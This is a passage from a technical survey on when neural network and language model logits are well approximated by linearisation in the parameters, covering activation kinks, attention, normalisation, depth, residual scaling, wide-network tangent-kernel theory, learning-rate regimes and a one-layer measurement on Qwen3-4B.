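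These errors are large enough to reverse the predicted direction of change. At τ = 0.5, the linearised logits predict that the third class's probability rises from 0.205 to 0.280, but it falls to 0.199. They also predict that the first class's probability falls from 0.682 to 0.655, but it rises to 0.695, even though that class's own logit is exactly linear.

Linear extrapolation from the starting point puts the second unit's output at −0.3 when τ = 0.5, but the ReLU keeps it at zero. A ReLU never lies below its tangent, so extrapolating past a kink can only underestimate the unit's output. The unit's outgoing weights determine whether this error raises or lowers each logit.

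A large network almost always has some units very close to their kinks, so any useful step will switch some of them. The error from a switch starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance past the kink. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) works out the average effect. If the pre-activations have a probability density p(h), and each shifts by a small amount δ, independently of its value, then a fraction of about |δ|p(0) of the units switch, with an average error of |δ|/2 each. The average error over all the units is therefore about δ²p(0)/2, which is quadratic in δ, as it would be for a smooth function.

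The second derivatives at the starting point do not include this part of the curve, because a ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. For the three-class network, these derivatives are (0, 1, −2), which predicts a remainder of (0, 0.125, −0.25) at τ = 0.5, the product part alone. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) describes a more extreme failure when the input moves instead of the parameters. A Hessian-based measure of nonlinearity is then zero for ReLU networks without normalisation, as if the network were linear.

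### Smooth activations

Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. It multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives GELU's second derivative, which peaks at about 0.80 when the input is zero, crosses zero at ±1.41 and reaches its minimum of about −0.11 at ±2. Linearising GELU over a pre-activation shift of δ therefore causes an error of at most about 0.4δ² in the unit's output.

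GELU bends at least as much as ReLU overall. The slope of each function goes from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, so both second derivatives integrate to 1. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) connects the two through a family of functions with a sharpness parameter β, which is 1 for GELU. As β grows, the curvature concentrates within about 1/β of zero, and in the limit it becomes the ReLU's kink.

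If the pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution and shift by 0.1, the average error per unit is about 0.0020 for ReLU and 0.0021 for GELU. The ReLU error comes entirely from the roughly 4% of units that switch, while the GELU error is spread over most of the layer. Replacing ReLU with GELU hardly changes the average bend in this case, but it makes the bend visible in the second derivatives at the start of the step. Some smooth activations also have singularities at complex values of τ, which can limit the Taylor series of the loss. Sao leaves these to later work.

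### Attention and normalisation

An attention layer contains several products. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so if both change, the score has a τ² term with coefficient q̇ · k̇/√m. The attention weights then multiply the value vectors, which can also change.

The softmax between these products bends even if the scores move in straight lines. For a single query, let ṡ_j be the rate of the score for token j, and let p_j be its attention weight. Differentiating the rule for the weights once more gives

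p̈_j = p_j [(ṡ_j − mean(ṡ))² − var(ṡ)]

with the mean and variance taken under the attention weights.

Suppose a query can attend to two tokens, and the first token's score is 2 higher than the second's. The first token's attention weight is then 0.881. If its lead grows by 1 per unit of τ, the linear prediction for the weight at τ = 2 is 1.09, which is impossible because an attention weight cannot exceed 1. The true value is 0.982.

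Normalisation adds a different source of curvature because it divides a vector by its own size, which changes as the parameters move. Suppose RMS normalisation is applied to a vector x that moves at right angles to itself by ρ times its own length. The linear prediction leaves the component along the original direction unchanged and adds a perpendicular component of relative size ρ. Exact normalisation also divides both components by √(1 + ρ²). At ρ = 0.1 this shrinks them by about 0.5%, but at ρ = 1 the true components are only 71% of the predicted ones.

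The error in the linear prediction therefore depends on the change in x relative to its size, so the same absolute change causes a larger error when x is short. Large and colleagues estimate that the second derivatives of layer normalisation and RMS normalisation are bounded by about 1 when the input has a root-mean-square size near 1. If only the length of x changes, normalisation undoes the change and the linear prediction is almost exact.

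### How depth compounds the error

A chain of L scalar weights illustrates how depth affects the products. Multiplying every weight by 1 + ε multiplies the output by (1 + ε)^L, while the linear prediction is a factor of 1 + Lε.

| Layers L | True factor, ε = 0.01 | Linear | True factor, ε = 0.05 | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.020 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.105 | 1.10 | 1.63 | 1.5 |
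| 50 | 1.64 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 3.5 |

For small ε, the error is about (L − 1)ε/2 times the predicted change. A 5% change per layer therefore causes little error in a two-layer chain but makes the linear prediction useless in a 50-layer chain.

These changes all push the output in the same direction. If half of the 50 weights rise by 5% and the other half fall by 5%, the linear approximation predicts no change, and the output falls by only 6%. A gradient step doesn't have this cancellation, because the gradient of the product with respect to any one weight is the whole product divided by that weight, so the relative changes all have the same sign. Random directions involve much more cancellation, so testing the approximation along them can make it look more accurate than it is for training steps. In layers with many units, the amount of compounding also depends on whether the changes in successive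 matrices align.

### A bound on the relative change

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, prove a matrix version of this compounding. Let f be the output of a network with L weight matrices W_k, and f̃ its output after each matrix has changed by ΔW_k. Then

‖f̃ − f‖/‖f‖ ≤ (Λκ²/λ)^L [Π_k (1 + ‖ΔW_k‖/‖W_k‖) − 1]

Each matrix norm here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The bracket has the same form as the scalar chain, with each layer's relative change in place of ε.

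The theorem covers fully connected networks without biases or skip connections. It also makes two assumptions:

- The activation function must preserve a vector's length, and the distance between any two vectors, to within factors of λ and Λ. A leaky ReLU satisfies this, because it shrinks negative inputs instead of removing them. An ordinary ReLU does not, and the paper models it by setting λ and Λ both to one half.
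- The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest must be at most κ for every weight matrix, before and after the step, and for every change ΔW_k.

The factor in front makes the bound very loose. For a 16-layer network whose leaky ReLUs have a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs, Λ/λ is 10, so the factor is at least 10¹⁶ even with perfectly conditioned matrices. The assumption about the changes is also doubtful for gradient steps. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the matrices may not have full rank, and suggest that a little noise in the updates would often fix this. But the later paper *Automatic Gradient Descent* assumes that each layer's gradient is effectively a rank-one matrix, and reports that this assumption works well in practice. A rank-one change has no finite κ if the layer is wider than one unit.

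The theorem is also limited because it bounds the total change in the output, including the part that the linear approximation predicts correctly. If only the output layer's parameters change, the bound is positive even though the linear approximation has no error. A second part of the theorem is more relevant to bending because it bounds the relative change in the Jacobian from each hidden layer to the output.

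In *Automatic Gradient Descent*, Bernstein and colleagues prove a bound for ReLU networks that needs no assumption about κ. Let r_k be the relative change in layer k, now measured by the largest singular value, and let B be the product of the input's length and the largest singular value of each weight matrix. The output then changes by at most B[Π(1 + r_k) − 1].

The same expansion gives a bound on the remainder itself, provided that no ReLU switches. Removing the terms that are linear in the r_k leaves

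‖remainder‖ ≤ B[Π_k (1 + r_k) − 1 − Σ_k r_k]

If each layer changes by a fraction η/L, the bracket is at most exp(η) − 1 − η, however deep the network is. This bound is about 0.005 for η = 0.1 and 0.72 for η = 1. B can be much larger than the actual logits, so the relative error can be large even when the bracket is small.

Bernstein and colleagues also measured the effect of depth, using perceptrons with 2 and 16 layers trained on handwritten digits. They froze each network at ten points in training and moved every layer along its gradient by the same relative amount. In the 16-layer network, the loss and the relative change in the first layer's gradient grew roughly exponentially with the size of the step. The growth was much milder in the 2-layer network. This fits the product form, but the measurements include the curvature of both the loss and the logits.

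### Controlling each layer's share of the step

If relative changes compound across layers, it makes sense for an optimiser to control them layer by layer. Bernstein and colleagues model the loss gradient as breaking down at the rate given by the bracket in their theorem, without the large factor in front. Under that model, a step along the gradient reduces the loss if every layer's relative change is less than 2^(1/L) − 1. The limit is 41% per layer with 2 layers, 4.4% with 16 and 1.4% with 50.

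The Fromage optimiser sets the relative change directly. It trained perceptrons at least 50 layers deep, while the standard optimisers tested failed beyond 25 layers. Deeper networks needed smaller relative changes, as the model predicts. *Automatic Gradient Descent* applies this rule by dividing each layer's relative change by the depth L.

Large and colleagues extend the idea to general architectures with the modular norm, which measures a step by the largest of its suitably scaled layer changes. Their main curvature result covers residual networks in which each block outputs (L − 1)/L of its input plus 1/L of a module's output, and the module does not amplify changes in its input. If the module's second derivatives are at most A for two weight changes, B for a weight change and an input change, and G for two input changes, then the whole network's second derivative with respect to its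 weights is at most A + B + G/3 at any depth. The error of the linear approximation is therefore at most (A + B + G/3)η²/2 for a step of size η in the modular norm.

This result depends on the 1/L multiplier. For a stack of L such modules without multipliers or skip connections, the same chain-rule argument bounds the curvature with respect to the input by LG. The result also needs bounded second derivatives everywhere, which rules out kinks. The image networks in the paper use the absolute value as their activation, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them. The guarantee also depends on conditions on the weights that held at initialisation but were not enforced during training.

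### Do residual connections keep logits straighter?

Residual connections give signals a short route through a deep network. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that this reduces the network's effective depth, but they did not test this.

In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, Yu and Tomasi (2019) consider simplified networks without batch normalisation, in which each skip connection spans a single layer. They prove that such a residual network computes exactly the same function as a plain network with 1 added to the weights that connect each channel to itself. The gradients are also identical. If both networks take the same step, their logits follow the same path and have the same remainder.

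The skip connection can still help by changing where training starts. Adding 0.01 to a scalar weight of 0.1 changes a plain layer's multiplier by 10%, but changes a residual layer's multiplier, which is 1.1, by only 0.9%. The difference is smaller for the matrices of a well-initialised plain network, which do not shrink their inputs as much.

Yu and Tomasi also found that residual networks were more stable under noise. In one block of a standard 20-layer network, their stability score averaged 0.20 with the skip connection and 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the corresponding plain block. The score describes how strongly a block passes on its actual input compared with a typical disturbance. It does not measure linearity, because the size of a response does not determine whether it is curved.

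*Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) proves that in plain ReLU networks, the tangent kernel's standard deviation across random initialisations grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. Littwin and colleagues found the same exponential growth in plain networks 500 units wide, while the relative variance in residual networks stayed roughly constant as they added layers. In their theorem for residual networks, the upper bound still grows exponentially with depth over width if the residual branches keep their full strength, but it stops growing with depth if the squares of the branch multipliers add up to a constant. These results describe how much the kernel varies between initialisations, so they are only indirect evidence of how it changes along a step.

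Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, measured the departure from linearity directly, in a toy residual network. Each of its L blocks has two scalar weights:

h_next = h + L^(−α) w₂ w₁ h

Larger values of α shrink the blocks more as the network gets deeper. For each block to contribute about 1/L of the total change, each weight must move by an amount of order L^(α−1). The part of a block's contribution that comes from w₁ and w₂ changing together is then of order L^(α−2), while the linear part is of order 1/L. The ratio of the first part to the second is of order L^(α−1). At α = 0.5 this ratio shrinks as 1/√L, so each block becomes linear in its own weights as the network gets deeper, but at α = 1 the ratio does not shrink.

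The measurements agreed with this. The gap between the true and linearised changes, as a fraction of the linearised change, fell as 1/√L at α = 0.5 but did not vanish at α = 1. With the two standard scalings, which have skip connections but no depth multiplier, the toy network diverged at large depth, so skip connections alone did not keep it close to linear.

Even at α = 0.5, the network's output is still nonlinear in the parameter step, because the blocks multiply each other. *Loo-P beyond Language* uses a similar scalar model and removes only the product term inside each block, noting that this does not linearise the full network. The size of each effect can be calculated for a single pass through 64 blocks, with both weights in every block starting at 1. Subtracting 1 from their product makes the network initially output 1, and every weight is then raised by 0.25 × L^(α−1).

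| Calculation | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| With products between blocks | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| With products inside blocks too (exact) | 1.66 | 1.75 |

Products between blocks cause an error of about 0.15 at both α = 0.5 and α = 1. Products inside blocks add only 0.01 at α = 0.5 and about 0.11 at α = 1, so the choice of α controls the smaller source of error in this example. The error from products between blocks stays bounded as depth grows because each block contributes only 1/L of the change. The error also stays bounded in a plain scalar chain whose relative weight changes shrink as 1/L.

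Residual connections plausibly make logits more linear for a given step size, because they can reduce each layer's relative change. The evidence is mostly indirect, and none of these papers compares the remainder of the logits in matched plain and residual networks after training.

A more linear block is not always desirable. Dey and colleagues chose α = 1 because it keeps every block nonlinear in its weights, and *MuCon* (2026) repeats their argument for a different optimiser. In transformers with 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, α = 1 needed 11.8% less computation than width-only scaling when each used its best shape, and 34.4% less at 179 layers. The α = 0.5 models needed more computation than width-only scaling in both comparisons. Part of the gain from α = 1 came from learning rates that transferred better between depths, so the saving doesn't show that the curvature itself helps.

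*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) finds that the right scaling depends on how many weight matrices each branch contains. A branch with only one matrix has no internal product of moving weights. Transformer branches contain several, and for them the α = 1 style of scaling kept the best learning rate stable across depths. When the researchers added another linear layer to every branch, that scaling still worked, but under the single-matrix scaling the best learning rate rose with depth.

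## Network width and the theory of when the linear model holds

Depth adds curvature to the logits, but widening the layers can reduce it. Around 2018, theorists found that certain networks become more nearly linear in their parameters as their layers get wider. In the infinite-width limit, a single linear expansion around the random starting point describes all of training, even though the parameters move far enough to fit the data. This result depends on the scale of the network's output and on the learning rate, and more recent work has found that the best training settings often fall outside its conditions.

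### Many small changes and little curvature

Liu and colleagues explain the effect with a network that has one hidden layer of m units and takes a single number x as input:

f = (1/√m) Σ_i b_i σ(w_i x)

The output weights b_i are fixed random signs, +1 or −1. Training changes only the hidden weights w_i, which start as standard normal random numbers.

Each hidden weight affects only its own unit, so the Hessian of f is diagonal, with entries b_i σ″(w_i x)x²/√m. Its norm is the largest absolute value among these entries. If |σ″| never exceeds β, the norm is therefore at most βx²/√m, which shrinks as the network widens. The squared length of the gradient sums contributions from every unit and equals the average of x²σ′(w_i x)² over the units, so it does not shrink with width.

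In the table, σ is tanh, x is 1, and weight i moves by b_i/√m, which makes a step of length 1.

| Width m | Change in each weight | Predicted change in output | Bound on the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.0038 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.00038 |

Each weight contributes only about 0.61/m to the output, but all m contributions have the same sign. The bound covers the worst direction of length 1. Along the direction used here, the remainder shrinks faster than the bound, roughly as 1/m, because the units' second derivatives have random signs and mostly cancel.

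If a step changes only one weight, the linear model's relative error is the same at any width m, because the slope and the curvature of the output both shrink as 1/√m.

The linear approximation improves with width because the Hessian shrinks. Liu and colleagues reject the common explanation that the weights of a wide network hardly move in training. Each weight moves by only about 1/√m, but the Euclidean length of the whole change stays roughly constant as the network widens, and the size of the remainder depends on that length and the Hessian.

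### Deeper networks and two exceptions

Liu and colleagues prove the same scaling for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with any fixed number of layers. With high probability, the norm of the Hessian is of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, at every parameter setting within any fixed distance of the random starting point, where m is now the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The gradient stays of order 1. The proof requires smooth activations and a linear output layer, so it does not cover ReLUs. It also does not cover attention.

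The output layer matters because any nonlinear function φ applied to f brings curvature of its own. The Hessian of φ(f) is

φ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + φ′(f) H

where H is the Hessian of f. The second term vanishes as the network widens, but the first is built from the gradient and stays the same size. The two networks f and φ(f) can have identical parameters and take identical steps, yet only f becomes linear, which is further evidence against the explanation from small weight changes.

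The theory applies to logits but not to probabilities, because the softmax is a nonlinear output layer. For a model such as Gemma 4, which applies a tanh to its logits, the width argument could at best cover the logits before the tanh. The tanh changes these values little while they are far below its limit.

A bottleneck, meaning a narrow layer inside a wide network, also prevents width from making the network nearly linear in its parameters, even if the narrow layer is itself linear. Suppose a wide network feeds a single linear unit with value g, and one last weight a multiplies g to give the output ag. The mixed second derivative with respect to a and the parameters of g is ∇g, which is of order 1 at every width. If a and g both rise by 0.1, the linear prediction misses the product of the two changes, 0.01, however wide the network is. The toy logit uw has the same product term.

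Neither exception prevents training from working. Liu and colleagues construct wide networks with nonlinear outputs that gradient descent provably fits to the training data, even though the networks stay far from linear throughout training.

### A theorem about whole training runs

In the original 2018 result, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler found that the tangent kernel stays constant during the training of certain infinitely wide networks. Liu and colleagues note that a model's tangent kernel is constant for all parameter values exactly when the model is linear in its parameters.

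A constant kernel makes training predictable. With squared loss and very small steps, the outputs on the training inputs follow

f(t) = y + exp(−ηKt)(f(0) − y)

where y contains the targets, η is the learning rate and K is the tangent kernel at the start. Each component of the error decays at its own fixed rate, so the end of training can be calculated without running it.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved how closely a finite network follows its linearised version. Their main theorem has these conditions:

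- The loss is squared error, and each step of gradient descent uses all the training examples.
- The learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where the two λs are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel on the training set. The smallest must be positive.
- The hidden layers all have the same width m. The network uses the "NTK parametrisation", in which every weight starts as a standard normal number and each layer divides its sum by the square root of its width.

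Then, for any input of length at most 1, the gap between the two models' outputs is of order 1/√m throughout training, with probability close to 1. Halving this bound requires four times the width. The theorem compares a network with a linearised model trained separately from the same initial parameters, whereas the remainder compares true and linearised logits at the same parameters.

Lee and colleagues also derived versions for cross-entropy and for momentum, and argued that the result holds in the standard parametrisation. This requires dividing the learning rate by the width, a condition that turned out to be important.

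The experiments agreed well with the theory at finite width. In ReLU networks with three hidden layers of width m, trained on 128 handwritten digits, the change in the kernel shrank nearly as fast as 1/m, although the theorem guarantees only 1/√m. A residual network with 1,024 channels per layer stayed close to its linearisation while training on all of CIFAR-10 with squared loss. The gap grew with the number of training examples, so a larger dataset needed a wider network.

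The linear model was less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared loss. With squared loss the logits settle at their targets, but with cross-entropy some of them keep growing late in training. If the network and its linearisation have already separated when this steady growth begins, the gap between them becomes much larger. Narrower networks separated from their linearisations earlier, so their gaps grew the most. The theory gives a reason to expect this, because a network that can classify every training example correctly can always lower the cross-entropy further by making its logits larger. There is therefore no fixed distance after which training is finished.

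### Linearity from scale alone

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave a criterion that does not involve width at all. They call training "lazy" when a model behaves like its linearisation from beginning to end. For squared loss, this happens if

(‖f(θ₀) − y‖/‖J‖) × (‖H‖/‖J‖) ≪ 1

where H now stands for the second derivatives of all the outputs. The first factor is roughly the distance the parameters must travel to fit the data. The second is the relative rate at which the Jacobian changes per unit of distance. Their product estimates how much the Jacobian changes over the whole journey. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Misiakiewicz and Montanari's condition makes the same comparison more strictly, because it uses the smallest singular value of the Jacobian in place of its norm.

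Multiplying a model's output by a large constant c can satisfy the criterion without making the model wider, provided that the output starts near zero, because the parameters then need to move only 1/c as far. The two-parameter toy logit uw is an example. Subtracting its starting value of 2 and multiplying by c gives c(2τ + 0.48τ²) along v = (0.6, 0.8). To raise this output by 2, the linear approximation gives a step of τ = 1/c, but the true rise is 2 + 0.48/c. The error therefore falls from 0.48 at c = 1 to 0.0048 at c = 100.

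Chizat and colleagues prove that the gap between the rescaled model and its linearisation is of order 1/c over any fixed training time. For strongly convex losses, such as squared error, the bound can hold throughout training if the model has enough parameters to fit the data. Cross-entropy is not strongly convex, so only the fixed-time result applies to it.

The same reasoning shows that the multiplier in front of a wide network matters as much as the width. If the one-hidden-layer network has a general multiplier c instead of 1/√m, its gradient has a length of order c√m and its Hessian has a norm of order c. For an output change of about 1, the criterion is then of order c/(c²m) = 1/(cm). This is 1/√m when c = 1/√m, so it vanishes as the width grows, but it stays of order 1 at every width when c = 1/m.

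In the network with the c = 1/m scaling, which theorists call the mean-field scaling, each weight must move by an amount of order 1 to change the output noticeably. With tanh units and x = 1, moving every weight by b_i gives a predicted change of 0.61 and a true change of 0.55 when m is large. If the weights move twice as far, the predicted change is 1.21 and the true change is 0.86. Making the network wider does not reduce either error.

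Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training comes less from having many parameters than from an implicit choice of scale. Liu and colleagues disagree, at least for the networks in the original theory. They point out that rescaling shortens the distance the parameters move during training, whereas these networks start with an error of ordinary size and have a small Hessian relative to the squared gradient. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an explanation, because both groups use the same criterion and the small Hessian depends on the 1/√m multiplier, which is a choice of scale.

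Chizat and colleagues also doubted that lazy training was desirable. In their experiments, the image classification accuracy of convolutional networks fell as they pushed training into the lazy regime, until the networks did no better than some classical linear methods. They thought lazy training was unlikely to explain the successes of deep learning.

### Bounds at finite width

For smooth activations, the Hessian bound limits the remainder to order τ²/√m. ReLU networks need a different argument, because their errors come from units that switch on or off.

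Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, prove a worst-case bound for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with fixed output signs and a 1/√m multiplier. Consider any two parameter settings within a distance R of the random start. With probability at least 1 − δ, expanding around one of them and predicting the output at the other gives an error of at most

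(3R^(1/3) + ln(N/δ)^(1/4)) / m^(1/6)

times the distance between them, on every one of the N training examples. The proof counts the units that could switch. A unit can switch only if its input started close to zero or its weights moved unusually far. Both groups are small in a wide network, and units outside them cause no error.

The bound is very loose at practical widths. For 1,000 examples, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is about 4.8. The gradient in this network has length at most 1, so the change the linear model predicts is at most the distance moved. The error bound falls below that distance only when the width m is above about 13,000 units, and it reaches a tenth of the distance when m is about 13 billion.

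*Provably Efficient Neural Estimation of Structural Equation Model* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) bounds the average error instead. For a ReLU network of the same form, the squared error within a distance B of the start, averaged over random initialisations and inputs, is of order B³/√m, so a typical error is of order B^(3/2)/m^(1/4). The paper assumes that the inputs do not concentrate near any plane through the origin, because many inputs there could lie close to the same unit's kink.

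| One-hidden-layer network | Error bound shrinks as | Extra width for a tenfold smaller bound |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth activation, worst case | m^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| ReLU, root mean square | m^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| ReLU, worst case | m^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 times |

The slow rates for ReLU are worst-case bounds that cover steps moving mainly the units closest to their kinks, so real steps may be more nearly linear. If a step shifts every unit's input by about 1/√m, regardless of how close that input is to zero, the earlier calculation for switching units gives an average error of order 1/m per unit. Summing over m units and dividing by √m gives a total error of at most order 1/√m, the same rate as for a smooth activation.

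### When depth grows with width

All of these limits keep the depth fixed while the width grows. In Liu and colleagues' bound on the Hessian, the constant factor grows at least as the cube of the depth, and exponentially if the layers can amplify their inputs. For networks with H hidden layers of width m, Liao and colleagues bound the part of the training error that comes from linearisation by a term proportional to H⁶/m^(1/6), up to logarithms. Doubling the depth multiplies that bound by 64, and offsetting the increase would take about 70 billion times the width. These are upper bounds, so actual networks may need far less width.

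As described earlier, the kernel's random variation grows exponentially in plain ReLU networks, which is firmer evidence that the ratio of depth to width matters. If depth and width grow together, the kernel never converges to the fixed matrix assumed in the infinite-width theory.

Language models are usually much wider than they are deep. Dey and colleagues report that many designs keep the width at around 100 times the number of layers, but they found that a ratio of about 10 can also be close to the most compute-efficient. Models with a ratio near 10 have residual connections and normalisation, so the exponential result for plain networks does not directly apply to them, but treating them as infinitely wide is not safe either.

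### Large learning rates

The width that the theory requires also depends on the learning rate η. Wu and colleagues extend the linear regime to arbitrarily large learning rates, including ones at which the loss oscillates before it falls, but the width must be at least of order η². In their fastest schedule, η is proportional to the number of steps T, so the width must grow at least as T². The constants are also so large that, with the logistic loss, their formula gives a width of more than 30 billion hidden units even in the easiest case. Wu and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate instead helps a network of ordinary width to leave the linear regime early in training.

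Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, studied the common practice of initialising a network of width m in the standard way and tuning one learning rate for all its layers. In the infinite-width theory, if the learning rate shrinks as 1/m or faster, the hidden features (the activations inside the network) stop changing during training as the network widens, and training becomes linear. If it shrinks more slowly, the logits grow without limit. Yet the best learning rates in practice often shrink only as about 1/√m, and training remains stable.

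The logits grow partly because of the output layer. One gradient step on an input changes the output weights by −ηgxᵀ, where x is the vector of last-layer features and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. On the same input, this changes the logits by −η‖x‖²g. Since ‖x‖² is proportional to the width m, a learning rate η proportional to 1/√m changes the logits by order √m.

With squared loss, g is the difference between the outputs and their targets, so larger outputs cause larger steps and training diverges. With cross-entropy, g is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so its entries always lie between −1 and 1. Haas and colleagues prove that this creates an intermediate regime, in which the logits grow without bound as width increases but the loss, gradients and features stay bounded. At the edge of that regime, where the learning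 rate shrinks as 1/√m, the hidden features change by the same amount at every width.

As before, the linearisation error arises from the output weights and the features changing together, not from the growth of the logits itself. Haas and colleagues' scaling rates give an estimate of its size, assuming the two changes are aligned.

| Learning rate | Change in hidden features | Change in logits | Error from joint changes | Relative error |
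|---|---|---|---|---|
| m^(−1) | m^(−1/2) | 1 | m^(−1/2) | m^(−1/2) |
| m^(−3/4) | m^(−1/4) | m^(1/4) | 1 | m^(−1/4) |
| m^(−1/2) | 1 | m^(1/2) | m^(1/2) | 1 |

The first row reproduces the rate in Lee and colleagues' theorem. In the last row, the relative error does not shrink with width, and the absolute error grows.

Haas and colleagues tested their predictions on fully connected networks up to 16,384 units wide and on GPT-style language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With plain stochastic gradient descent and cross-entropy, the largest stable learning rate shrank at close to the predicted 1/√m in both kinds of network, and the best learning rate was usually near it. With squared loss, both rates shrank at close to 1/m. With Adam, the best rate for language models shrank at about 1/√m when the normalisation layers had trainable parameters, but at closer to 1/m when they did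 not.

They also tested a simpler explanation for the infinite-width theory's failure, that weight updates and activations lose their alignment in real networks. Over about 2,000 batches of language-model training, alignment weakened somewhat, but by nearly the same amount at every width. The theory was therefore largely right about how the layers scale, but its prediction of linear training failed because people choose learning rates too large for it to hold.

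In 2019, Lee and colleagues suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might operate in the linear regime. Haas and colleagues' results are strong evidence against this for networks trained with cross-entropy at their best learning rates.

### Parametrisations that keep features changing

Some newer parametrisations are designed to avoid the linear limit. The best known is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which sets the initial scale and learning rate of each type of layer so that the amount each layer's features change during training stays roughly constant as the network widens. The logits stay bounded, and the best learning rate for a narrow model also works for a wide one.

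CompleteP, the α = 1 scaling from Dey and colleagues' work on deep residual networks, builds on μP. It multiplies the final layer's output by a factor proportional to 1/m, as in the mean-field network. With Adam-type training, it also makes the learning rate of the hidden weight matrices proportional to 1/m. At infinite width, training behaviour is well defined, but the network is not linear in its parameters.

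Keeping each block nonlinear in its own weights is part of a broader requirement that Dey and colleagues call complete feature learning. Each layer's features must also remain nonlinear in the parameters of all earlier layers, however wide and deep the model becomes. Of the scalings they consider, only α = 1 meets this requirement. In their experiments with transformers trained on 300 million tokens, it was also the only one that kept the best learning rate and initial weight scale stable between 2 and 128 layers. This stability greatly reduces the compute needed for tuning, which gives developers a practical reason to use a scaling that keeps the logits from becoming linear as width grows.

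The linear approximation can still be accurate for a short step in such a network. If training looks the same at every width, the relative remainder for a typical optimiser step should barely depend on width, so a measurement on a narrow model should give a reasonable estimate for a wider one. A smaller learning rate would still reduce the remainder.

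## Measured linearity in trained networks and language models

Theory can predict when logits should be nearly linear, but researchers have to measure how linear they are in a particular trained network. Published measurements are hard to compare, partly because researchers use two different tests.

### Two kinds of comparison

A same-parameters comparison measures the remainder, which is the difference between the network's logits and the linearised logits at the same new parameters. Jeffares and colleagues used this kind of comparison in their tests on handwritten digits.

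A separate-training comparison starts a network and its linearisation from the same point, trains each with its own gradients, and compares their outputs afterwards. Lee and colleagues' theorem about wide networks concerns this gap. Write f̄ for the linearised model and θ̄ for the parameters it reaches. The gap then splits exactly into two parts:

f(θ) − f̄(θ̄) = [f(θ) − f̄(θ)] + J(θ − θ̄)

The bracketed expression is the remainder. The last term, where J is the Jacobian at the start, arises because the two models have reached different parameters.

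The two parts can cancel. Suppose a network's output is uw, both weights start at 1, and the target is 3. Training the network moves both weights to √3, or about 1.73. The linearised output is 1 + (u − 1) + (w − 1), so training the linearised model moves both of its weights to 2. Both models output 3, so the separate-training gap is zero. But at the network's final weights, the linearised output is 2.46, which leaves a remainder of 0.54.

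The size of the remainder therefore can't be inferred from the size of the separate-training gap. The gap can be large even when the remainder is small, because the last term can dominate.

### One layer of a language model

Chang and colleagues compared predicted and actual logit changes from moving the same parameters in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters. For each of 100 factual prompts, they computed the gradient g of the correct token's logit with respect to the parameters of layer 10, following knowledge-editing methods that target a layer's MLP (its feed-forward part). They then moved those parameters a distance η along g/‖g‖. The linear prediction for the logit change is η‖g‖. For each step size, they regressed the actual changes on the predicted ones.

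| Step size η | Regression slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The approximation is excellent for step sizes up to 0.001 and useful at 0.01. The slope is about 1% too low at 0.001 and 11% too low at 0.01. This is consistent with a relative error proportional to the step size, which Taylor's formula predicts when the second derivative is roughly constant. The approximation fails at 0.1, where R² is 0.19. Predictions for a given step size differ only through the gradient's length, ‖g‖, so this R² means that ‖g‖ explains only about a fifth of the variation in the logit's actual change.

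The slope of 0.97 at the smallest step is slightly odd, since curvature should matter least there. Rounding is a likely cause, because the experiment subtracts two nearly equal logits, as a finite difference does.

This test favours the linear approximation in some respects. Each step follows the direction in which the measured logit rises fastest, so the predicted change is as large as possible for the step's length. Other tokens' logits will usually have smaller slopes along that direction, and their relative errors could be much larger. The experiment did not measure them, so it doesn't show whether the linearised logits give the right probabilities. It also left out other layers and joint updates. When several layers change together, products between their weight changes add curvature that a one-layer test cannot detect.

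The step sizes are absolute distances, which makes them hard to apply to another model. One MLP in a model of this size contains roughly 75 million weights. With a typical weight size of 0.02, their L2 norm is about 170, so a step of 0.1 is only 0.06% of the norm. An Adam step with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ can change each weight by about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Across all 75 million weights, that is a distance of 0.17, which is larger than the step at which the approximation failed.

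The table gives a limit for only one type of direction, so it does not show that such an Adam step is nonlinear. The gradient from one short prompt has a rank of at most the number of tokens in the prompt, so Chang and colleagues' steps concentrate the change in a few directions of each weight matrix. An Adam step spreads the change far more evenly. A usable limit for optimiser steps would have to be measured separately.

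### All the logits at once

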